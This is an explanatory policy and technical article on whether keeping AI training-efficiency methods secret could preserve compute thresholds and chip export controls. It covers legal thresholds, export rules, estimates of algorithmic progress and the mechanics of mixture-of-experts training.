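# Keeping AI training-efficiency methods secret to slow the spread of dangerous capability

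## The claim and the barriers built on training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. The most capable models have generally been those trained with the most compute, and governments have relied on this pattern to build two kinds of barriers. Some laws impose duties on any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and export controls restrict the sale of the chips that supply it. Both barriers weaken when someone finds a training method that reaches the same capability with fewer operations. One proposed remedy is for the leading companies to keep their best methods secret, so that states and groups with little compute would still need as much of it as before, for as long as the secret holds.

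### How training compute is counted

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text comes in tokens, fragments a little shorter than a word on average. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction, then spends roughly twice that effort working out how each parameter should change. Two operations plus four gives the usual rule of thumb:

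training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones used to process any one token. In many recent models they are a small fraction of the total, and the inactive ones add almost nothing to the FLOP count. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule fits the main phase of training better than later phases in which the model generates its own practice answers. It also leaves out failed experiments.

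AI models become more capable in a fairly regular way as training compute grows. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, with each tenfold increase in compute cutting the error by about the same proportion. Useful skills such as programming have tended to improve as this error fell. Developers responded by buying hardware. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and a single leading model could need millions by 2030.

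That curve describes a given training method, and a better method shifts it. A method's compute-efficiency multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for a fixed capability. With a multiplier of three, a capability that used to take 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 FLOP.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and to pose systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. The Act allows the figure to be updated but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, contains no formula for adjusting it automatically.

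The American thresholds are now in state law and are ten times higher. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) describes it as the first US state law specifically on transparency and risk management for the most advanced models. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same 10^26 figure. Its duties, which include reporting safety incidents within 72 hours, begin in January 2027. At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP from 2023 until President Trump revoked it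 in January 2025.

None of these laws forbids training a large model, but several proposed international agreements would. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a specified amount of total compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, between 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP, at which licensing or monitoring starts. Both ranges span a factor of a thousand, which suggests there is little agreement on the amount of compute at which danger begins.

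Any training-compute threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could have it after about two years at the slowest of these rates, or in less than seven months at the fastest. Regulators can lower the threshold to keep up, but each cut brings in more developers who pose no danger. *The Closing Window* describes a limiting case in which a single consumer GPU would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, making governance through compute infeasible.

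Thresholds have other weaknesses that secrecy about training methods would not fix. A developer can train a model with less compute and make up for it by using more when the model runs, letting it reason for longer or sampling many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 when it makes repeated attempts. The EU threshold does not count the compute used to run the model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, authorities also have no independent technical means of checking the training figures that developers report.

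### Export controls on chips

The second barrier restricts access to hardware. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. Its stated reason, which it repeated in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was that China could use AI models trained on such chips to modernize its military, including by designing weapons of mass destruction.

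The 2022 rule covered the A100 and H100 from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, so Nvidia quickly made versions for China, the A800 and H800. In these, it reduced the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS closed this loophole in 2023 by changing what it measured, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. The new test used total processing performance and performance density.

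Total processing performance, or TPP, is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, so trading precision for speed doesn't raise the score. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Limits on density can cover small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. The 2023 rule set the main control threshold at a TPP of 4,800, with a lower threshold for dense chips.

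In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which extended chip controls worldwide and added a control on the parameters, or weights, of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip, the H200, to China in exchange for payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines the legal basis for this arrangement.

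Three documents from 2026 largely define the position as of December:

- Since January 15, BIS has reviewed applications to export chips to China case by case if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, a class that includes the H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. For anything faster, the presumption is denial.
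- On May 31 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, need a license wherever in the world they are located.
- On November 19 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It extends the controls to chips in overseas data centers that rent large amounts of compute to such companies, adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, and formally rescinds the 2025 framework.

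The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "large amounts" as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000 at one data center or across linked ones. That is about 760 H100-class chips. Running for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they would perform a little under 10^25 operations, so a Chinese company renting just below the limit could train a model close to the EU threshold. With a training method three times as efficient, the same chips could achieve what would otherwise take nearly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Their TPP under the export rules would stay the same, because TPP measures chip speed regardless of the software.

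Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a policy centered on hardware is no longer enough, because developers can now advance through better algorithms and model designs as well as more computing power. It proposes layered restrictions, including compute thresholds, but the same efficiency gains would weaken those thresholds. Harithas views the long-run prospects of the export controls more favorably, arguing that improvised chip supplies will not suffice once a training run needs millions of chips, but also names compute-efficient algorithms as a likely way for China to get around the controls.

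### Two kinds of compute-poor actor

A compute-poor actor is a state or group with far less training compute than the leading developers. The term covers two very different cases.

The first is a state cut off from the best chips, with China as the main example. Harithas estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, excluding smuggled chips. He judged that China could still probably assemble a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which matched the largest American training runs of the time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s passes 10^25 FLOP in about three days. Thresholds in European or Californian law do not stop a government from training a model for its own use, and the supply of chips is the constraint on such a state.

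The second is a small group that must keep its costs down or stay unnoticed. It may be able to buy chips legally, so export controls hardly affect it, but it cannot afford many, and a large cluster would attract attention. *How to Catch a GPU* includes a proposal to regulate clusters of 16 or more H100s. At a realistic rate of use, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, so they would need five years to reach 10^24 and 50 years to reach 10^25. A method with a multiplier of ten would cut the five years to six months. Such a group cannot match the leading developers and gains only when a dangerous capability becomes cheap in absolute terms. Unlike a large state, it may also lack the engineers to use an advanced method.

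### Where the argument for secrecy came from

The best-known early statement of the case is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness, an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. The chapter is about espionage, and in it Aschenbrenner argued that American AI companies had to protect two assets from the Chinese government: the weights of their finished models, and their "algorithmic secrets", the technical advances behind those models. He thought the secrets needed protection first, because the companies were already making the discoveries that later systems would depend on.

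Aschenbrenner thought training efficiency was improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and expected several orders of magnitude of improvement before AI matched human abilities in general. If American companies could defend their methods, the advantage "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". Export controls, by comparison, raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a leak of one year's methods would offset that increase. Aschenbrenner also thought that scaling up alone would fail as developers ran out of training text, leaving a country without the new methods stuck.

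At a threefold improvement a year, a tenfold advantage is about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage about four. The estimate therefore assumes that the secrets last that long and that Chinese researchers independently discover few of them in that time. Aschenbrenner's evidence that secrecy can work was indirect. Quantitative trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. Aschenbrenner also guessed that only dozens of people at a company need to know how a given breakthrough is implemented. Neither point shows how long an AI training method has stayed secret.

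The chapter concedes that strict security would slow research, but Aschenbrenner argues that the country would do better to work at 90 percent speed and keep its lead than to lose the lead altogether. He values the lead partly because it would allow time for safety work, with a reasonable margin if the lead is one or two years and none if it is one or two months.

### The six premises

Aschenbrenner wanted to preserve an American lead over China. The claim here also covers small groups and legal thresholds, but it is limited to secrecy about training methods and leaves out the theft of finished models. The claim depends on six premises.

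| Premise | What would defeat it | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Efficiency gains are large and fast. | Gains that are small, or that come mostly from using more compute | How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls; Sparse mixture-of-experts training; Low-precision arithmetic; Data quality |
| 2. Compute-poor actors could use them. | Methods that pay off only at great scale, or that need rare hardware or skills | Who gains when a method becomes public |
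| 3. Much of the gain is private. | Most of the gain coming from published research | How much of the gain stays with one developer |
| 4. It stays private long enough to matter. | Quick leaks, rediscovery, or spread through suppliers | How long a secret training method stays secret; Chip vendors, cloud providers and open frameworks as channels |
| 5. Those actors have no other route to the capability. | Smuggled or rented chips, models anyone can download, or training on a stronger model's outputs | States under chip export controls: the evidence from China; Small groups, open-weight models and compute thresholds |
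| 6. The resulting delay covers dangerous capability and can be put to use. | A delay that is too short, affects only harmless abilities, or goes unused | How much delay secrecy can buy |

The first two premises imply that efficiency gains threaten the barriers. The next three imply that secrecy would be an effective response, and the sixth implies that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. All six must hold for the same actor and the same capability, which is demanding. Keeping a valuable method secret, for instance, might not hinder a small group that can download a model someone else has trained.

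Strong evidence for the first two premises can count against the fourth, because rivals will work harder to copy or rediscover a larger and more useful gain. Most of the premises are also matters of degree. Keeping a method private for eight months instead of three years still causes some delay, and whether that delay is useful depends on what governments and developers would do with the time.

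## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The case for secrecy assumes that training methods improve quickly. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year, a range too wide to plan with. Much of the spread arises because researchers measured different things. The low figure covers only the main phase of training, and only up to 2023, while the high one comes from the test scores of finished models released since then.

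### Multipliers and effective compute

A method's compute-efficiency multiplier holds only for a particular capability and scale, because, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many innovations help little in small training runs and more in large ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and occasionally of about 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, quotes the passage. Multipliers multiply together when the methods do not interfere with one another, so two methods with multipliers of 1.2 and one with a multiplier of 2 would cut the compute needed for a capability by a factor of 2.9.

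Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. It is the compute a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model with the methods of that date. If methods became six times as efficient between 2025 and 2026, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 terms. Legal thresholds count only the 2 × 10^25 operations that the chips performed.

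Other improvements make AI cheaper without reducing the number of operations in training. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar. Higher utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves, gets more operations out of the same chips in the same time. Both help a developer that is short of money or chips, but neither keeps a training run under a compute threshold. The cost of inference, or running a finished model, has also fallen fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes most of that fall to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Amodei's figures do not fully separate these kinds of improvement, because the multiplier is defined in dollars and includes ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware.

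### Why catch-up is the rate to measure

An actor with little compute only needs to match a capability that a leading developer has already shown, but it must do so with far less compute than the leader used. The relevant rate is therefore catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability.

Catch-up is also easier to observe than progress at the frontier. Researchers can measure it from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure how much new methods have advanced the frontier, they have to estimate what old methods would have achieved with today's compute, usually by extrapolating from much smaller training runs.

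The two rates can differ a good deal. A follower knows that the capability is possible, may have learned how the leader achieved it, and can train on text that the leader's model generated. An estimate of how fast the barriers weaken should include these advantages. But secrecy about training methods would not remove all of them, so the catch-up rate is an upper limit on how much secrecy could slow that weakening.

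### Pretraining from 2012 to 2023

The usual historical figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. The paper relates the performance of 231 language models to their date and scale. It measures performance by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity reflects pretraining, the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

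The compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, usually rounded to threefold, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The transformer, the architecture of today's language models, accounted for almost two years' worth of this progress. The 2022 "Chinchilla" findings on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text accounted for another 8 to 16 months' worth.

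Epoch AI attributed only 5 to 40 percent of the improvement in performance to new algorithms and the rest to more compute and data. Its researchers warned that these contributions were hard to separate because developers adopted better methods and bought more chips during the same years. A bigger limitation for measuring catch-up is that the estimate leaves out post-training, the later phase in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, write code and reason through problems.

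Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show how much post-training can add to a model's capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, had almost identical pretraining results. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's index of general capability. A measure based on perplexity would have shown no progress among the three. Post-training also uses compute, so not all of the rise is a gain in efficiency.

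### Estimates from benchmark scores

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, capture the effect of post-training. Their drawback is that each covers a narrow range of difficulty: weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many of them into a single scale. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted the equation

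score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores on a given benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because different benchmarks have some tested models in common, the fit can place GPT-2 and GPT-5 on the same scale even though no single test suits both.

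The next step relates capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + q

The slope k is the return on extra compute, and q is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year. For constant capability, that rise reduces ln F by 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, about 6, each year.

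That central figure rests on a slope estimated from only twelve models. Using the slope from Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year, and using the slope from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also estimated the slope from every model with a compute figure, which gave a rate of about 3, but they expect this to be an underestimate. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the slope fitted for compute includes some of the gain from better methods.

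The main estimate also leaves out distilled models, which suits a study of the frontier better than one of catch-up. Adding them made little difference, giving a central estimate of about fivefold a year. An appendix measures catch-up more directly. It takes models within a narrow band of capability and fits a line through those that used less compute than any before them. Across ten overlapping bands, the median fall in compute was about tenfold a year, ranging from twofold to 400-fold. Ho and colleagues trusted this method less and gave an example of how it can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

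An independent analysis from December 2025 relied mainly on the direct method. It combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of the index, the analyst found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. The median slope implied a 16-fold fall in compute each year, and a mean that gave more weight to levels with more data implied a nearly 60-fold fall.

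A comparison of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family supports a similar rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 in a year. Some of the newer model's advantage came from reasoning at length before it answered, which shifts part of the compute from training to use. But the pretrained versions of the two models, which had not yet been trained to reason this way, were also close in ability.

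The main objection was that when a model that used compute wastefully is the first to reach a capability level, the next developer to reach it appears to have made an enormous advance. According to one critic, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Grok 3's level about a week after it with much less compute, but nobody had found a tenfold efficiency improvement in that week. At that level of the index, the fitted rate of decline in required compute was about 30,000-fold a year.

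The analyst reran the calculation without the two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44. Several levels that neither model influenced still showed rates between 16 and 26. The critic accepted that the two models did not account for the results, but preferred the median, pointing out that a mean is not robust if removing two data points changes it that much. Newer models may also score well because developers prepared them for these particular tests, or because the questions leaked into their training text.

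Errors in the compute estimates bias the result in the same direction, because the method selects the model that used the least compute at each capability level, so a mistakenly low figure will set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave a fall of about 200 times a year, until the analyst corrected the entries for a couple of models. The critic and the analyst ended with similar forecasts. For one level of the index, the critic forecast a fall of about 13 times over the following year, and the analyst forecast 20 times, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. Both thought 3 times a year was too low for catch-up.

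The evidence from finished models suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 6 and 20 each year. The estimate of 60 depends on an average that a few extreme cases can shift, and the estimate of 3 measures something narrower.

### What "algorithmic progress" contains

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* disputes that better algorithms have produced steady exponential gains in efficiency. Its author, who claims no experience training language models, estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer, have yielded less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Methods that let a model handle long documents have probably been very important, but the author could not quantify their effect. Fitting the software to a particular set of chips might make training 20 times as fast as a careless first version,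 but these gains are limited because chip utilization cannot exceed 100 percent. The essay attributes much of the remaining improvement to better training data. It also lists changes, such as long reasoning and image handling, that give a model new abilities and have no obvious efficiency multiplier.

On this view, Epoch AI's halving time is partly an artifact of growing scale. Suppose the transformer's efficiency advantage over its predecessor was ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. A field that adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would seem to have gained another factor of ten from better algorithms by 2025, although nobody had improved an algorithm in those seven years. The essay takes this argument from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues.

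Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The essay objects that this estimate may count some gains twice. For example, a company might run its chips at 60 percent utilization, then buy many more and find that utilization falls to 40 percent on the larger cluster. Its engineers work until utilization is back at 60 percent. Anyone who counts their work as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, has counted the same gain twice.

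A small open project called nanochat matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data clearly reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 a year, well below the other estimates. This is only a rough check, because the division is a guess and GPT-2 is very small by current standards. Several of the newer methods help least at that scale.

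These points weaken long-range forecasts more than the evidence of past catch-up, because one-off gains may not continue at the same rate. But an actor with little compute benefits from needing less of it, whether the reduction came from an algorithm or a better dataset, and the benchmark studies measure the whole reduction in training operations. The essay does affect what a developer would have to keep secret. If data has contributed more than algorithms, guarding the model's design would protect only the smaller source of the gains.

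### The evidence from 2026

All of these estimates rest on models released before 2026, and progress has since sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. They were writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thought that compute-efficiency gains made up a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

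Benchmark scores have not accelerated to the same degree. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also studied Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. More compute may explain some of either trend, so neither converts directly into a catch-up rate. Still, the trends make the older estimates more likely to be too low for 2026 than too high.

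On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded to OpenAI with figures for the Claude models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is mainly about whether companies should use pretraining loss to pace AI development, but Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that training compute had become a much poorer guide to a model's abilities than pretraining loss. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had tended to overestimate the compute involved.

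Some of the world's most capable models have therefore been trained with less compute than the threshold that legislators in California and New York set to identify them. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

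Anthropic did not disclose which new algorithms each Claude model used or how much each one contributed, as 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) notes. The word "most" in its statement also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, observed in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the statement is compatible with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guessed that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods found since are three times as efficient, a model of that level would still take 10^26 FLOP.

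Kaplan added that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Compute figures for a single training run leave out the experiments used to develop the method. A method can therefore take a lot of compute to develop but little to use. This strengthens the case for secrecy, because an actor with enough compute for the final run might not have enough for the research that led to it.

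### How quickly a threshold erodes

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to drop from F₀ to F₁ is

t = ln(F₀ / F₁) / ln r years

If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, other developers could later reach it with less compute. The table shows how many months that would take with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and with 10^24 FLOP, the lowest prohibition level among the proposed international agreements. The last column uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what 16 H100 chips can perform in a year.

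| Yearly fall in compute | Halving time | Months to 10^25 FLOP | Months to 10^24 FLOP | Months to 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 25 | 50 | 68 |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 | 31 | 42 |
| 16 times | 3.0 months | 10 | 20 | 27 |
| 60 times | 2.0 months | 7 | 13 | 18 |

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 16 a year, a legislature would struggle to keep up. The compute needed would fall about twentyfold in the 13 months between the signing of New York's RAISE Act and the start of its duties. At a factor of 3 a year, it would fall a little more than threefold over the same period, and a regulator that revised its threshold every two years could roughly keep pace.

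The right-hand columns are less certain than the column for 10^25. They are correct only if the same rate holds while the compute requirement falls by a factor of 100 or 500, but the benchmark studies followed most capabilities for a couple of years at most. If the first model to show the capability used compute inefficiently, the requirement would fall quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. A small group with 16 chips might then wait much longer than 27 months, even if a state with a large cluster caught up within the first year.

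## Sparse mixture-of-experts training

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, a design called a sparse mixture of experts. The model beat a much larger predecessor with about a tenth of the training compute. The design provides one of the largest efficiency gains that outsiders can measure, but it is difficult to keep secret because Google researchers published the core idea in 2017.

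### How the router works

In each layer of a transformer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the feed-forward parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, in each layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

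The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the procedure in full. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. All but the first three contain 256 experts for the router to choose from, plus a shared expert that processes every token. Each of these layers works as follows:

1. The token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers. The router compares it with a list of the same length that it has learned for each expert, and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
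2. The router selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight and the shared expert process the token.
4. The layer weights the output of each chosen expert by its share of the eight scores. It adds these outputs to the shared expert's output and the original token, and passes the sum to the next layer.

The other 248 experts perform no multiplications for that token, and the token provides no information about how to adjust them. Choosing among the experts takes little computation. The router performs about 1.8 million multiplications per layer, while a single expert has about 44 million parameters. Across the whole model, the experts account for about 656 billion of the 671 billion parameters but only 23 billion of the 37 billion active ones. Doubling the number of experts would therefore nearly double the size of the model but barely change the number of operations per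 token.

The extra parameters help because different tokens use different experts, so the model can store more than a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, tested whether dividing a network into pieces helps by itself. When they split a dense network into smaller parts without adding parameters, the models got worse.

### What goes wrong

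Without correction, a router keeps choosing the same few experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017) explained that the experts chosen most often learn faster, so the router chooses them even more. The rarely used experts take up memory to little benefit, and chips holding the popular ones delay all the others. The 2017 paper penalized uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse by steering tokens away from the experts that suit them best. DeepSeek relied mainly on a gentler correction. After each training step, it lowered the selection score of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raised that of every underloaded one, without changing the weight given to their outputs.

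Each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts processes only one token in 32, even with a perfectly balanced load. Chips work efficiently when they apply the same parameters to many tokens at once, so the developer has to gather tokens from many chips into large batches.

Idle experts also take up memory, because the next token may need them. At two bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's parameters would fill 17 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, before counting anything else that training has to store. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Tokens had to travel to their experts and back in every layer, and this traffic would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers devised a schedule that moves data and calculates at the same time. They also sent each token to at most four servers, because the links between servers were less than a third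 as fast as those within a server. They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data.

### DeepSeek-V3's training compute

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The company's own count is slightly higher, at about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). Both counts are at most a little over a third of the European threshold.

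A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same text, 18 times as much. That ratio overstates the saving, because the extra computation would almost certainly make the dense model more capable. A compute-efficiency multiplier compares the compute needed to reach the same capability, so the comparison should use a smaller dense model.

Comparisons with real dense models give very different answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 2,448 billion operations per token, nearly ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 394 billion, about 1.6 times as many. DeepSeek-V3 beat both on most benchmarks, but the three companies used different training data. The Llama model was slightly better at predicting ordinary text, while DeepSeek-V3 led clearly in mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek had raised the share of both subjects in its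 data. Some of DeepSeek-V3's advantage therefore probably came from its data rather than its use of experts.

### Multipliers at equal quality

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a model's design from that of its data. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. They measured "efficiency leverage", a compute-efficiency multiplier equal to the training compute of a dense model divided by that of a mixture-of-experts model with the same prediction error.

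They then trained two more models on the same trillion tokens. One was dense, with 6.1 billion parameters. The other was sparse, with 17.5 billion parameters, of which only 0.85 billion were active, and a router that chose 12 of 384 experts. By the usual rule, the dense model took 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP and the sparse one 5.1 × 10^21, a ratio of 7.2. Their final prediction errors differed by less than 0.01, and the sparse model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense one. But the sparse model led by 16 points on one programming test and trailed by 12 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, so the multiplier for a particular dangerous capability could be well above or below seven.

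Tian and colleagues found that the multiplier rises as a model becomes sparser and as its training compute grows. For experts of about the best size, their fitted equation reduces to approximately

multiplier = (A + 0.016)^−(0.076 × log₁₀ C − 1.03)

where A is the share of experts that process a given token and C is the training compute in FLOP. It gives these values:

| Share of experts active | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
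|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 percent | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 3.1 percent | 4.5 | 7.1 | 11 |
| 0.8 percent | 6.2 | 11 | 19 |

The last column is an extrapolation, since the main experiments stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOP. For DeepSeek-V3 the equation gives about 12, which would make it equivalent to a dense model with about 440 billion parameters. That is at least consistent with its results against Llama 3.1 405B.

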